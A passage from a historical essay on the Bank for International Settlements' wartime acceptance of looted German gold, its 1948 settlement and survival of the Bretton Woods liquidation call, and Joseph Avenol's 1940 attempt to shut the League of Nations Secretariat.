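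A depositor's payments from a sight account do not show where its bars went. Between June 1940 and March 1941, for example, the Reichsbank paid the Yugoslav railways 4,656 kilograms of gold through the BIS, but only 3,138 kilograms of the bars it delivered during the war went to Yugoslavia's central bank. The BIS made up the difference from other gold and used German bars in its dealings with other central banks.

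During the war, 21,472 kilograms of gold left the Reichsbank's accounts with the BIS. This was more than the new deliveries because the accounts also held pre-war gold and gold that the Reichsbank had bought from the BIS.

| Use of the gold | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Interest on the BIS's pre-war investments in Germany | 7,792 |
| Withdrawals by the Reichsbank | 5,809 |
| Payments to the Yugoslav railways | 4,656 |
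| Postal payments to nine central banks | 1,362 |
| Sales to the BIS for Swiss francs | 1,350 |
| Exchange for gold in another depot | 503 |

Germany paid its interest to the BIS in Swiss francs until March 1940, then partly in gold, and from January 1943 entirely in gold. The BIS bought the gold and kept the purchase price as payment of the interest. In 1943 and 1944 the Reichsbank delivered about 200 kilograms in most months, roughly what it owed. The Reichsbank also sold the BIS 1,350 kilograms for 6.6 million francs, and the BIS resold that gold to the central banks of Romania and Bulgaria.

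After the war the BIS worked out where each bar had gone. By February 1947 Romania's central bank had received 3,893 kilograms of the new German gold, Yugoslavia's 3,138, Bulgaria's 1,119, Portugal's 799 and Switzerland's 699. The BIS still had the remaining 3,893 kilograms, coincidentally the same amount that Romania's central bank had received.

### The gold at Konstanz

The Reichsbank's last delivery of gold to the BIS never reached Berne. On 12 April 1945, less than a month before Germany surrendered, the Reichsbank set aside 34 gold bars and 31 cases of gold coins for the BIS at its branch in Konstanz, a German town on the Swiss border. The gold weighed 1,526 kilograms and was an advance on the interest due in 1945. The Swiss authorities refused to let it into the country, so it stayed in Konstanz in the BIS's name.

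The refusal seems to conflict with Switzerland's promise, in the BIS's charter, not to restrict the movement of the bank's gold even in wartime. Switzerland could perhaps have replied that the charter did not oblige it to help a collapsing German government ship out gold of doubtful origin. The BIS's note mentions no protest, and few people would have sympathized with one in April 1945. If Switzerland did break its promise, it helped anyone with a claim to the gold by keeping the gold in one place until the Allies could examine it.

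### How investigators identified the looted gold

In September 1945 the BIS offered to help central banks looking for stolen gold. According to its *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1948), the bank listed every bar it had received from Germany, with full details, and went through the evidence with the French and Belgian central banks in 1946 and the Dutch central bank in 1947. But many of the bars had new markings, because the Prussian Mint had recast a substantial part of the looted gold and stamped it with pre-war dates.

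Allied forces had captured the records of the mint and the Reichsbank in Germany. The mint's records revealed the disguise, and investigators used both sets to trace the gold delivered to the BIS. They found that 2,094 kilograms had come from the Dutch central bank, 1,607 from the Belgian and 37 from the Italian.

On its website the BIS says it "cooperated fully" with the investigation. The US government study *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* describes the bank as more reluctant at first. In the summer of 1945 General Clay, of the American military government in Germany, recommended demanding that Allied experts inspect all the bank's gold, books and files. In October McKittrick told one of Clay's officials that the BIS would not turn over its records, but would check them against any details of looted bars that the Allies supplied. He then promised to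 cooperate, but still did not agree to open the bank's internal records. The bank's charter did not make its archives inviolable, but they were in Switzerland, where the American military had no authority.

The same American study, like other accounts, wrongly states that the BIS later acknowledged acquiring 13,542 kilograms of looted monetary gold. That was the weight of all the new German deliveries. Wylie writes that the Nazis sold the BIS gold worth over 428 million Swiss francs, much of it looted. At the price the BIS was paying, about 4,910 francs a kilogram, that would be some 87 tonnes, but the BIS reports buying only 71 tonnes from all sellers during the war.

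### What the count leaves out

The figure of 28 per cent is a minimum because it covers only gold that investigators could trace to a central bank. The Reichsbank may not have had legitimate title to the rest.

The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand reviewed the Bank for International Settlements' 1997 note on its gold operations before the bank announced the note's publication in *Note on Gold Operations; Opening of the BIS's archives* (1997). The auditors had free access to the bank's records, matched every transaction in the note to the bank's books and found none missing. The Swiss National Bank confirmed the transactions in which it had taken part, but the auditors were still waiting for confirmation from the other central banks. They did not review currency dealings or gold transactions with anyone but the Reichsbank, and they expressed no opinion on the background to the transactions.

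In December 1943, when German forces occupied Rome and northern Italy, the BIS received 15,795 kilograms of gold from the Bank of Italy. The audit did not cover this transaction, which was larger than all the new Reichsbank deliveries combined. The BIS describes it as repayment of its pre-war investments in Italy. After the war, some US Treasury officials wanted to pursue $17 million of gold that the BIS had allegedly taken from Italy with German help. They probably meant this payment, since the amounts are close.

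The investigators also did not look for gold taken from individuals. The best evidence on that comes from the Bergier Commission, a group of historians and other experts whom the Swiss government appointed in 1996 to examine the country's wartime conduct. The commission's interim report, *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War* (James and Tanner, 1998), concentrated on the Swiss National Bank. The commission found that bars containing gold from victims of the camps had reached Switzerland with nothing to distinguish them from other bars. According to the news agency JTA, the Swiss National Bank's purchases included more than 260 pounds (about 120 kilograms) of such gold.

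The BIS received its German bars through the Reichsbank's account at the Swiss National Bank, so some of them may have contained victims' gold too. Nobody has shown that they did, and historians may never settle the question. Thoms (1948) testified in *Sworn Statement in which Former Reichsbank Employee Albert Thoms Reports* that the SS, which ran the camps, made 76 deliveries of valuables to the Reichsbank under the name Melmer. According to the statement's editors, the register of these deliveries was apparently destroyed in West Germany in the 1970s, and most of the melted dental gold went to two German banks, not to Switzerland.

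### The Washington Agreement

The United States, Britain and France were collecting looted monetary gold in a common pool to share among the countries that had lost gold. They set up a commission to run the pool in September 1946, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997). That same year, the BIS's board decided to return any gold if there was reasonably convincing evidence that it had been looted.

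The BIS also wanted to recover its American assets, which had been blocked since 1941. In April 1948 the US Treasury planned to ask the bank for 3,705 kilograms of gold, access to records of all its gold transactions from January 1939 to September 1945, and another year in which the Allies could make claims. The Treasury also wanted the bank to give up the gold at Konstanz.

The final terms were much better for the bank. On 13 May 1948 it agreed to hand over 3,740 kilograms, the identified amount rounded up. In return, the three governments waived all claims against it over looted gold from Germany, on behalf of every government that had signed the 1946 agreement on German reparations and those countries' central banks. The waiver did not allow another year of claims. The bank also received the Konstanz gold, and on the same day the US Treasury agreed to release the bank's blocked funds.

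The UK Parliament's *Exchanges of Letters between the Governments of the United Kingdom* (1948) lists the gold agreement as a treaty that took effect the day it was signed. Three governments thus settled with a bank owned mostly by central banks much as they would have with a state.

The BIS dates the return of the gold to 24 June 1948, though the American study dates its arrival at the Bank of England to 6 July. The BIS handed over the 232 German bars it still had, weighing 2,786 kilograms, and made up the rest from its own gold in London. In September it sold the Konstanz coins on the private market.

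The BIS had received a tenth of the returned gold on behalf of another central bank, so its own loss from the settlement was 3,366 kilograms, less than half the weight of the gold that Germany had paid it in interest.

### What the managers knew

In its 1948 report, the Bank for International Settlements admitted that it had risked taking gold that did not lawfully belong to the Reichsbank. It said that on each occasion it had asked for an assurance that the Reichsbank had owned the gold since before the war, and that neither it nor the Swiss National Bank could have found out where the gold came from. It also argued that it could not refuse the payments because they were due under contract and because, without them, its holdings of German currency would have grown, which would have amounted to economic help for a belligerent.

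The last argument has some merit, because interest that a creditor leaves in the debtor's country works like a new loan. But it only explains why the bank wanted to be paid, not why it took the Reichsbank's word about the gold when the Reichsbank had a reason to lie.

Personal trust was probably part of the reason. In February 1945 McKittrick told Orvis Schmidt, a US Treasury official, that the BIS had stayed neutral by dealing with senior Reichsbank men whom he considered cool towards the Nazi regime. According to an article in Ny Tid, Ivar Rooth, the governor of Sweden's central bank, said he was convinced that the Reichsbank's vice-president, Emil Puhl, had told only the truth.

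The bars themselves gave some grounds for suspicion. The lists in the BIS note show that 76 bars delivered between March and June 1943, weighing about 900 kilograms, bore the date 1942. The date shows only when a mint cast the bar, and the Reichsbank might have recast its own old gold. Still, a wartime casting date fitted poorly with an assurance that the gold was pre-war property. For deliveries from August 1943 onwards, every date in the lists is 1939 or earlier. The managers in Basel could have asked about the dates, though they may not have known them at the time because the bars were in Berne.

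They could also have compared what Germany owned with what it was spending. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* reports that American officials estimated at the end of the war that Germany had about $200 million in monetary gold in 1940 and sent roughly $400 million to Switzerland during the war. Germany's deliveries to the BIS, worth about $15 million, were too small to show that it was spending more gold than it had owned. But Ernst Weber, the chairman of the BIS's board, was also president of the Swiss National Bank and was well placed to see how much German gold was arriving in Switzerland. The BIS's note mentions no warning from him.

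By February 1945 McKittrick, the BIS's president, knew that Germany had Belgium's gold. When Schmidt, an American official, asked him where it was, he replied that it was still in the Reichsbank's vaults. He was wrong, because the BIS received 1,607 kilograms of it during the war. He may have believed what he said, since the Reichsbank had disguised the bars. But even after this conversation, the BIS accepted another interest payment in gold in March and the Konstanz gold in April.

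None of this proves that the managers knew they were taking stolen gold, but it makes the US State Department's 1948 statement that the bank had "inadvertently acquired" the gold rather generous. Germany occupied the Netherlands and Belgium from the summer of 1940, and the managers had already seen in Prague how it could get hold of another country's reserves. They had reason to demand evidence well before 1943, and by the spring of 1945 they had little excuse for not doing so.

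### Whether immunity removed a check

Buyers of stolen property normally risk losing it if the owner traces it and persuades a court to seize it. The BIS's immunity from seizure greatly reduced that risk in Switzerland. If a Dutch official had recognized Dutch bars in the BIS's account in 1943, he would have had trouble getting them back without the bank's consent. The bank therefore had less reason to ask where its gold came from. In Kitco News' *A century of power and secrecy* (2024), Adam LeBor, who wrote *Tower of Basel*, associates the bank's history with secrecy and a lack of accountability, and points to its founding by international treaty.

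The Swiss National Bank is a useful comparison with the BIS because it operated under ordinary Swiss law. It bought $280 million of German gold, and according to JTA, the Bergier Commission concluded that the bank made no effort to ensure that none of this was victims' gold. If the threat of seizure had made central banks careful, the Swiss National Bank should have been more careful than the BIS. The threat was weak for both because the Dutch and Belgian central banks could hardly sue from occupied capitals, and the Reichsbank had disguised many of the bars.

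Immunity probably did more harm by adding to the lack of supervision. No national regulator had a duty to examine the BIS's gold, and the bank's board was not meeting. The few managers in Basel therefore decided for themselves whether to accept the gold on which most of the bank's income depended.

Two governments restrained the bank with measures that its 1930 immunities were meant to prevent. Switzerland turned back the Konstanz gold, and the United States, which had never accepted those immunities, kept the bank's dollars blocked until it settled. Switzerland's own settlement in 1946 followed a similar pattern. According to an introduction to the legal opinion *Consultation pour la Banque Nationale Suisse* (Sauser-Hall, 1946), the Americans had frozen Swiss gold in 1941, and Switzerland agreed to provide 250 million francs.

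A charter could keep the ban on seizure and still let owners bring claims to stolen gold before an independent tribunal. This would have helped the Dutch and the Belgians after the war, but not during it, while the evidence was in the Prussian Mint. During the war, the BIS could have held German gold in a blocked account and recognized it as payment only after someone had checked its origin. At Konstanz, Switzerland's refusal forced roughly that arrangement on the BIS, which still received its gold in 1948, after the American and French authorities confirmed they had no further claims to it.

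## The Bretton Woods resolution to liquidate the bank

In July 1944, while the BIS was still accepting German gold, delegates from forty-four Allied countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Resolution V of the conference's Final Act recommended "the liquidation of the Bank for International Settlements at the earliest possible moment". Nobody carried out the resolution or, according to Wrenn, rescinded it.

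### From a Norwegian draft to Resolution V

Norway, then under German occupation, proposed the resolution. Its draft called for the bank's liquidation and for a commission to examine the bank's management and transactions during the war. Mikesell, a US Treasury economist on the conference's technical staff, recalls in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that other European delegations supported the resolution because of allegations that the bank had helped Germany move assets looted from occupied countries.

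Two of the conference's three commissions dealt with the IMF and the World Bank. The third, under Eduardo Suárez of Mexico, handled all other matters, and each delegation had one vote in it, according to a New Zealand report digitized by the National Library of New Zealand. The commission's own report, in a copy published by CVCE (2003), a research centre on European integration, lists the recommendation to liquidate the bank under "Enemy Assets, Looted Property, and Related Matters".

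The American delegation was split. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, and his deputy Harry Dexter White wanted to liquidate the bank at once. The State Department thought this was a political question that the conference should leave alone. The subject was also embarrassing, Mikesell writes, because the BIS had an American president, and one of the American delegates, Ned Brown, came from a bank that had helped found it.

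John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted to delay liquidation until the IMF existed. He cited an obligation that Britain had accepted when it joined the BIS, but did not explain it. He probably meant the agreements of 1930.

As a compromise, the delegates kept the call for liquidation but set no date and dropped the inquiry. According to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, this wording let the bank continue during the war, as Keynes and Dean Acheson of the State Department wished. Wrenn dates the removal of the inquiry to November 1944, but the commission had already adopted the shorter text in July. Dropping the inquiry may have helped the bank as much as the missing deadline did. Investigators would have started asking about the gold while the Reichsbank was still delivering it, although they would have needed the bank's cooperation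 to see the books.

Rivalry with the World Bank was a motive for the resolution, alongside looted assets. *Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?* (Bernholz 2009) quotes a confidential report by a Swiss observer at the conference, who wrote that White hated the BIS because several people had suggested it could do the World Bank's job. The observer plainly disliked White, but American officials later gave rivalry as a motive too.

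The same observer reports that White's group proposed barring any country from the IMF for as long as it had relations with the BIS. A majority rejected this after "furious debates". The proposal threatened the BIS much more than Resolution V did, because it would have worked without dissolving the bank. Each government would have had to choose between the BIS and access to the IMF's credit, and could have abandoned the BIS without the other members' permission, leaving it to shrink.

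### Who could dissolve the bank

A recommendation does not legally bind even the governments that vote for it, and most of the governments with a say over the bank's charter were not at Bretton Woods. Only three of the seven parties to the 1930 convention had delegations there: Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. The other four were Germany and Japan, which were enemies, Switzerland, which was neutral, and Italy.

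One lawful way to close the bank was for Switzerland to repeal the bank's charter with the agreement of the other six parties. In July 1944, that would have meant asking Germany and Japan. After the war, the Allies could perhaps have consented on Germany's behalf, or required both countries to consent in a peace treaty.

The bank's members could also dissolve it. According to Bernholz, this required a three-quarters majority at the general meeting, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes could block it. If votes followed shares, Germany could have blocked liquidation in 1944 with the shares it controlled. After the liberation of western Europe, the Belgian, Dutch and French central banks could vote freely again, and they wanted to keep the bank.

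The general meeting could not decide anything until then. Time's *Suspense Account* describes the annual meeting of June 1945, at which the Swiss chairman, Ernst Weber, sat alone at the table. The article suggests that the year might be the bank's last.

The economist Edwin Truman, whom Wrenn quotes, says governments let the matter drop partly because they would have needed a new treaty. If Bernholz is right about the three-quarters vote, Truman overstates the obstacle, because governments that wanted to close the bank could have pressed their central banks to vote for liquidation. The United States was outside both the convention and the bank, so it had to persuade others to take one of these routes.

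### Four years of American pressure

Soon after the conference, Morgenthau wrote to all the countries that had adopted the resolution and asked them to act on it immediately. Weber asked his colleagues at the Swiss National Bank whether he should resign as the BIS's chairman, and they advised him to stay. Bernholz quotes the minutes of one of the bank's supervisory committees, which record that all central banks wanted the BIS to survive, but that the Swiss National Bank had no special reason of its own to oppose abolition.

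McKittrick, the BIS's president, defended the bank in a letter to the Allied finance ministers on 2 May 1945, arguing that it had complied with the 1930 agreement throughout the war. Morgenthau refused to answer. When he asked the British government on 14 July for its position on liquidation, it did not reply. He left office a week later.

Hugh Dalton, who became Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer that same month, agreed with the Americans. He wrote on a Treasury memorandum, "But why don't we liquidate the BIS?" He added that it smelled of the years when Hjalmar Schacht ran the Reichsbank and Montagu Norman the Bank of England. But his officials advised delay. One reason, according to Wrenn, who cites Toniolo's history of the BIS, was that liquidation would have cost the Bank of England money.

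Morgenthau's successors, Fred Vinson and John Snyder, kept asking the British for talks. The British eventually agreed, tentatively, that the IMF and the World Bank should take over part of the BIS, but they never finalized the agreement.

The campaign to liquidate the bank hindered the return of looted gold. In September 1946 the American government learned that the BIS was offering to pay France $1.6 million for looted Belgian gold. The Treasury and the State Department were reluctant to let France accept. They preferred to include the claim in the Allies' common programme and feared that a separate settlement would make the bank look innocent and complicate the effort to close it. Some Treasury officials recommended a harassment campaign to weaken the bank if liquidation proved impossible.

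By May 1947 this hostility seemed to be fading. Maurice Frère, governor of Belgium's central bank and Weber's successor as chairman of the BIS, visited Washington with the BIS's general manager, Roger Auboin. They reported on their return that the "Bretton Woods circles" would no longer press for liquidation. Both men had an obvious interest in spreading this news, but a Federal Reserve study the following month also found that the World Bank, the BIS's supposed rival, now supported keeping it.

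In November 1947 France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed an agreement to offset debts among themselves, because they were short of the gold and dollars they needed to pay each other. The BIS became their agent, and they reported their balances to it every month. If France owed Belgium, Belgium owed Italy and Italy owed France, for example, the BIS could cancel the same amount from each debt without anyone sending gold.

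### The secret staff paper

The American government reconsidered its policy in the National Advisory Council's *Bank for International Settlements*, a secret paper (Staff Draft No. 202). The council coordinated American policy in the IMF and the World Bank. Its founding statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 286b*, made the Treasury Secretary chairman and gave seats to the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, among others.

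The paper is undated. It mentions the bank's clearing work, so the staff wrote it after the agreement of November 1947. It also describes the bank as "apparently willing" to compensate the Allies for the looted gold, so it predates the settlement of 13 May 1948. The spring of 1948 is the most likely date because the Treasury was already planning to release the bank's blocked dollars, which a Treasury representative discussed with Auboin on 19 February 1948.

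The staff committee judged the results of the American efforts "practically nil". It explained that the conference had adopted Resolution V partly because delegates expected the BIS to compete seriously with the IMF and the World Bank and to serve no useful purpose. It added that, for some representatives, the suspicion that the BIS had collaborated with Germany was a further reason.

The committee thought neither reason was still strong enough to justify liquidating the BIS. The IMF and the World Bank no longer expected competition from the BIS and thought it might be of some use to them. The committee called the charge of collaboration contentious and "not necessarily important" for deciding what to do about the BIS now that conditions had changed.

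The committee's main argument was that most, and perhaps all, of the countries that had voted with the United States in 1944 no longer wanted to carry out the resolution. It inferred this from their statements and from the choice of the BIS as clearing agent. It argued that no other country would act unless the United States did, and that resistance would be even greater than just after the conference. The committee doubted that the United States could succeed even if it kept trying.

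The committee therefore recommended that the American directors of the IMF and the World Bank tell their boards that the United States would stop urging liquidation and considered the issue closed, unless another member wanted to pursue it. It saw no need to revoke the resolution formally. Wrenn dates the official end of the American campaign to 13 May 1948, the day of the gold settlement.

### Why the bank survived

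Despite that coincidence of dates, the staff paper gives the gold settlement a smaller role in the bank's survival than Wrenn and Bernholz do. Wrenn describes a compromise in which the bank gave up gold in exchange for its survival, and Bernholz writes that governments accepted the bank's continued existence only after it had agreed to return the gold. But the committee wanted to drop liquidation before there was a settlement, and it did not make its advice depend on one. In return for the gold, the bank mainly got the release of its dollars and an end to the Allies' claims. Its willingness to return the gold presumably made the retreat easier to defend in Washington, and an outright refusal might have revived the campaign.

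The bank's usefulness mattered more, but the order of events limits how much it can explain. The United States had already failed for three years to get the bank liquidated, and Washington had shown signs of softening, before the bank became a clearing agent. The staff committee treated the clearing job as proof that European governments had changed their minds, but did not argue that European payments would suffer without the bank. Those governments' preference for the bank was strong enough to prevail again in 1950, when, according to Bernholz, they made it the agent of a larger payments union despite initial opposition from the IMF and the United States.

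The support of European central banks best explains the bank's survival across the whole period, since they backed it even when it had little business and no settlement to offer. Bernholz lists the central banks of Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and later Italy among its supporters, along with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He argues that they persuaded their finance ministries to keep postponing liquidation until the political climate changed. His evidence comes largely from the minutes of the Swiss National Bank, whose president had been the BIS's chairman. But the staff paper confirms the result from the American side, and Dalton, a minister hostile to the BIS, achieved little when his officials and his central bank preferred to wait.

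Bernholz also suggests that central bankers defend the BIS because they enjoy its meetings and may hope for a job there. These motives can't have mattered much in 1944, since the governors had not met in Basel for five years. The Dutch and Belgian central banks even supported the BIS after learning that it had received their own gold.

Wrenn mentions the Cold War as another reason for Washington's loss of interest. The Cold War may have influenced the politicians, but the staff paper does not mention the Soviet Union. Personnel changes explain little by themselves, because Vinson and Snyder continued the campaign after Morgenthau left.

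The bank's legal form made the central banks' support effective. The rules on who could dissolve the bank allowed a minority of its members to prevent liquidation by doing nothing. A supporter in London could simply say that the earliest possible moment for liquidation had not yet come, without defending the bank's wartime record in public or refusing the Americans outright. The immunities in the bank's charter did not matter here, since Resolution V did not propose to seize anything. The bank also funded itself from its own earnings, so the United States had no annual contribution to withhold, and the bank stayed open even though the freezing of its dollars hurt it.

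The legal obstacle was weaker where the United States could write its own treaty. Bernholz notes that the peace treaty of 1951 required Japan, a founder of the BIS, to leave it. He sees this as a sign of lasting American hatred of the bank, though the aim may have been as much to strip a defeated country of its pre-war financial rights. Japan's central bank later rejoined.

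## Joseph Avenol and the League of Nations Secretariat in 1940

The League of Nations, like the BIS, kept its headquarters in neutral Switzerland during the Second World War. But the League depended on yearly contributions from its members, whereas the BIS funded itself from its own earnings. The BIS's managers also wanted to keep it open, while the League's Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, tried to close the League in the summer of 1940. Avenol, a French economist and civil servant, had run the Secretariat, the League's permanent staff, since 1933.

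### The emergency powers of 1938 and 1939

The League's political bodies were the Assembly, in which every member had a vote, and the smaller Council. Neither could act without meeting, and a war might prevent delegates from travelling. According to the historian Jane Mumby, the Assembly therefore gave its administrative and financial powers in 1938 to the Secretary-General and the Supervisory Commission, a small committee that oversaw the League's budget. In 1939 it also gave them the Council's powers. After its December 1939 session, which expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, the Assembly did not meet again until 1946.

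Formally, Avenol had to share these powers with the Commission. But its members lived in different countries, and by the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied Norway, the home of its chairman, Carl Hambro. The French member was the governor of the Bank of France. Avenol was in Geneva every day, controlled the staff's contracts and drafted the budget. He also seems to have decided when the Commission met. Edwards (2013) reports in *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47*, a doctoral thesis based on British, French and League archives, that Avenol refused to call a meeting when his deputy, Seán Lester, pleaded for one. The Assembly had prepared for a war in which it could not meet, but not for a Secretary-General who no longer wanted the League to continue, and the war had suspended the bodies that could have replaced him.

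Avenol had also got rid of several officials who might have resisted him. *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020), another doctoral thesis, describes how he forced out his chief of staff, the head of the health section and a British official in the second half of 1938. All three disliked his deference to the dictatorships or to the British and French policy of appeasing them. An American diplomat reported at the time that Britain and France were pressing Avenol to purge such critics. These two dominant members had thus helped to weaken the Secretariat before the war began, without violating the League's immunities.

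### From May to September 1940

On 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west, Avenol sent his staff a circular telling them they were free "both morally and administratively" to suspend their contracts or resign. Arthur Sweetser, an American official, thought that any government reading the circular would have wondered why it was still paying for the office. On 15 June, with France collapsing, a second circular asked everyone thinking of leaving to resign by the end of the month.

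The British minister in Bern, David Kelly, called on Avenol on 27 June to object. Avenol replied that he had 200 employees doing nothing and intended to halve their number. Kelly pointed out that dismissed staff would have to travel home through a war zone and would lose their diplomatic immunities just when they most needed them. Avenol said vaguely that he might organize an evacuation train.

Mumby estimates that more than 80 per cent of the staff left after the invasion of western Europe. This fits the figures in Moraes's thesis, which show a drop from 540 staff in December 1939 to about 100 at the end of 1940. Edwards gives 654 for 1939 and 99 for 1943. Some officials left because Avenol abolished their posts, while others wanted to leave Switzerland or work for their own governments.

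The British Foreign Office worried that Avenol was discriminating against British staff. Kelly asked the League's treasurer, Seymour Jacklin, a South African, who denied it and said that most of the departing British staff "were very anxious to go". Avenol was hostile to Britain, however, and on 25 July he wrote to the French foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, blaming British influence for the League's decline.

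Baudouin served in the government of Marshal Pétain, which had signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June and soon settled in Vichy. The League had earlier chosen Vichy as its refuge in case Germany invaded Switzerland, and Lester had just arranged to bring its documents back from there. On 4 July Avenol wrote to Baudouin, declaring his full support for Pétain and offering to resign if the government wished. A few days later, after the British navy had attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, he sent a French colleague, René Charron, to Vichy with further advice. Avenol questioned whether France should stay in a League dominated by Britain, and noted that withdrawal took two years, during which France could still influence the organization.

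On 13 July Avenol received Baudouin's reply that France would welcome his resignation and expected him to leave within about three weeks, after settling the succession. Vichy wanted to stay in the League, which it saw as a possible meeting ground with Britain, but did not want a Frenchman in charge. The Irish diplomat Francis T. Cremins passed on a comment that the resignation was "finally the result of French instruction" (*Code telegram from Francis T. Cremins to the Department of External Affairs*, 1940).

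Avenol did not tell his colleagues about the letter. He tried to remove Lester, a former journalist who had represented the League in Danzig until the local Nazis made his position impossible. On 17 July, Lester wrote in his diary that Avenol had offered him "unlimited holiday with full pay and a chance to get to Ireland". Lester refused. Avenol also asked Thanassis Aghnides, the Greek under secretary-general, to run the Secretariat with limited powers, but he refused too. According to the UN archive's summary of Lester's papers for *19 July 1940 (1)* (1940), Avenol had falsely assured Aghnides that the treasurer agreed with his plans.

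Avenol announced his resignation in the last week of July but gave no date for leaving. He proposed that a committee of three, which he would chair, should manage the League's money, and that he should be paid 2,000 Swiss francs a month. In 1951 he told the legal scholar Stephen Schwebel that he had offered to help without a salary. Jacklin found the proposal neither logical nor in line with precedent. *31 July 1940 (2)* (1940), another summary of Lester's papers, reports that by that date Avenol was saying he would take no part in a finance committee.

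The League had about £3 million in liquid assets, with £700,000 in London, largely in gold, and the rest in Paris and New York. Avenol ordered Jacklin, the treasurer, to move funds from British and American banks to Switzerland but gave no reason. Jacklin told him he would do so "over his dead body", then divided the money into earmarked funds to make it harder to misuse. Avenol could not move it alone because he needed Jacklin's signature.

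On 9 August Avenol told the Supervisory Commission that the Assembly could not meet to approve a budget, that an administration without one "loses all right to spend", and that the League should therefore cease its activities. His legal argument was poor because the Assembly had handed over its financial powers in 1938 to cover this situation. There was no 1941 budget mainly because he had refused to draft one. According to Moraes, the Commission and the Council rejected the plan.

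For most of August it was unclear who was in charge. Avenol had asked Lester on 26 July to act in his place, but reserved some decisions for himself and made others depend on the treasurer's consent. On 20 August he told members that Lester had been acting Secretary-General since July. Lester objected in a memorandum that Avenol had kept deciding every major question without consulting him, according to the archive summary *22 August 1940* (1940). The British government gave a third account on 21 August, when a minister told Parliament that Avenol's resignation had not yet taken effect (Hansard).

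Avenol spent the last part of August in Vichy looking for a job. Pétain received him, but Pierre Laval, his most powerful minister, twice refused to. Avenol gave up his office on 31 August. Lester took the oath as acting Secretary-General on the afternoon of 2 September, beside an empty chair that his colleagues had put out for Avenol.

### What Avenol wanted

Historians disagree much more about Avenol's motives than about these events. Moraes argues that Avenol had a consistent programme, a form of "fascist internationalism". On this reading, Avenol sincerely wanted an international organization, but one in which states cooperated on economic matters without common laws or democratic principles. Such a body could have included Germany and Italy.

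One piece of evidence is the Bruce Report of August 1939, which proposed a central committee to direct the League's economic and social work. Moraes, following the historian Patricia Clavin, argues that Avenol wanted this work to replace the League's political role and draw the dictatorships back in. Another historian, Martin Dubin, denies that the report was a tool of appeasement, since Britain and France would have dominated the committee and the Assembly would have kept control of the budget. Dubin seems right about the published report, which also limited non-members' role. But Avenol's colleagues had moderated his proposals by then, so the report is an unreliable guide to what he had hoped for.

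The evidence for the summer of 1940 comes largely from Lester's diary. In late June, he wrote that Avenol had made a note about a possible league of European states, which would use the League's name and take orders from non-members. In July, Avenol told him that he was not sure Hitler wanted a League but was fairly sure Mussolini would, as a counterweight to Germany. Lester also recorded that Avenol had tried to reach the German consul through Aghnides, and Laval through a French official of the International Labour Organization. Both men refused to help.

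Edwards treats the diary with caution. Lester and Avenol were barely speaking, so Lester learned much of this from Aghnides, who admitted in 1965 that he no longer trusted his own memory of these events. Edwards found no record of an approach to Germany in Avenol's papers or in the Vichy files, and Avenol flatly denied having made one. British diplomats reported similar accusations at the time, but some of these came from Lester, so their reports are only partly independent of his diary.

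Charron is a better witness because he was Avenol's ally. He told Kelly that Avenol was shocked to learn that Vichy had no interest in placing the League at the service of the "New Order" in Europe. It is therefore hard to doubt that Avenol had proposed something like this, at least to the French.

A letter from Avenol to Sweetser, in which he wrote that the German and Italian programmes "contain things which one can no longer reject", is weaker evidence than it looks. Moraes dates it to 1 September 1940, but in the quoted passage Avenol calls 1941 the start of a historic era, so he may well have written it a year later. In that case the letter is evidence of his views in retirement, when he no longer ran the League.

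Avenol said he was winding down a body with nothing left to do. He told Schwebel that he had not wanted the League's symbol to be officials "discredited by their idleness". Schwebel was sympathetic and asked what anyone could expect of a Secretary-General whose organization was politically dead. The record partly supports Avenol's explanation. As early as March 1939, he had told a Swiss official that in a war he would keep only a small staff and send home everyone who was not Swiss. In May 1940, critics in Paris accused him of extravagance for keeping so many staff.

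But the members had told Avenol to keep the Secretariat going, and they had not abandoned it. The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, telegraphed him on 30 May, expressing confidence that he was preserving it as a working organization. Even Vichy wanted the League to survive. Edwards adds that the Secretariat had already made savings to cover the shortfall in its income, so lack of money did not justify such rapid cuts. An orderly closure also would not have required Avenol to chair a finance committee or move the League's money to Switzerland.

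Edwards concludes that Avenol was an opportunist. She points out that on 27 July, two days after disparaging Britain to Baudouin, he sent Halifax a warm telegram of thanks. Her reading fits the order of events best. The staff cuts began before Germany's victory, the talk of a new Europe became serious once France had fallen, and the attempt to end the League for lack of a budget came after Vichy had shown no interest in either Avenol or his plan. Lester thought the last two steps were connected, and that if Avenol could not use the League for the new Europe, he would not let it survive for its original purpose. Moraes may still be right that Avenol found a German-led Europe attractive for reasons he had held for years, since an opportunist with liberal convictions would probably have looked for his opportunity elsewhere.

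### A threat from inside

No one attacked the Palais des Nations, the League's headquarters. In June, Lester heard reports of German troops massing in the Black Forest as if to invade Switzerland, but they never did. But a German official did take over the Paris building of the League's related institute for intellectual cooperation and moved some of its files to Germany. The institute's director had already paid the staff, given them three months' leave and flown to the United States.

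In Geneva the danger came from the head of the organization and from its shrinking income, and immunities gave no protection against either. Article 7 of the Covenant restrained governments from interfering with League officials, but it could not stop an official from asking his own government for instructions and following them. Lester and the other deputy secretary-general, Frank Walters, felt the same loyalty as Avenol and had also offered their services to their own countries. Jacklin later said that Avenol had been quite correct to offer Vichy his resignation. That is a reasonable view of the offer alone, but it does not extend to the advice Avenol sent with Charron, which suggested to a member of the League how it might leave.

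Avenol's power over the staff was more damaging because it was lawful. He could end officials' immunities by cancelling their contracts, whereas a foreign government that expelled them from Geneva would have caused a diplomatic crisis. Outside courts were unlikely to restrain him, since the League's immunity tended to keep them out of its internal affairs.

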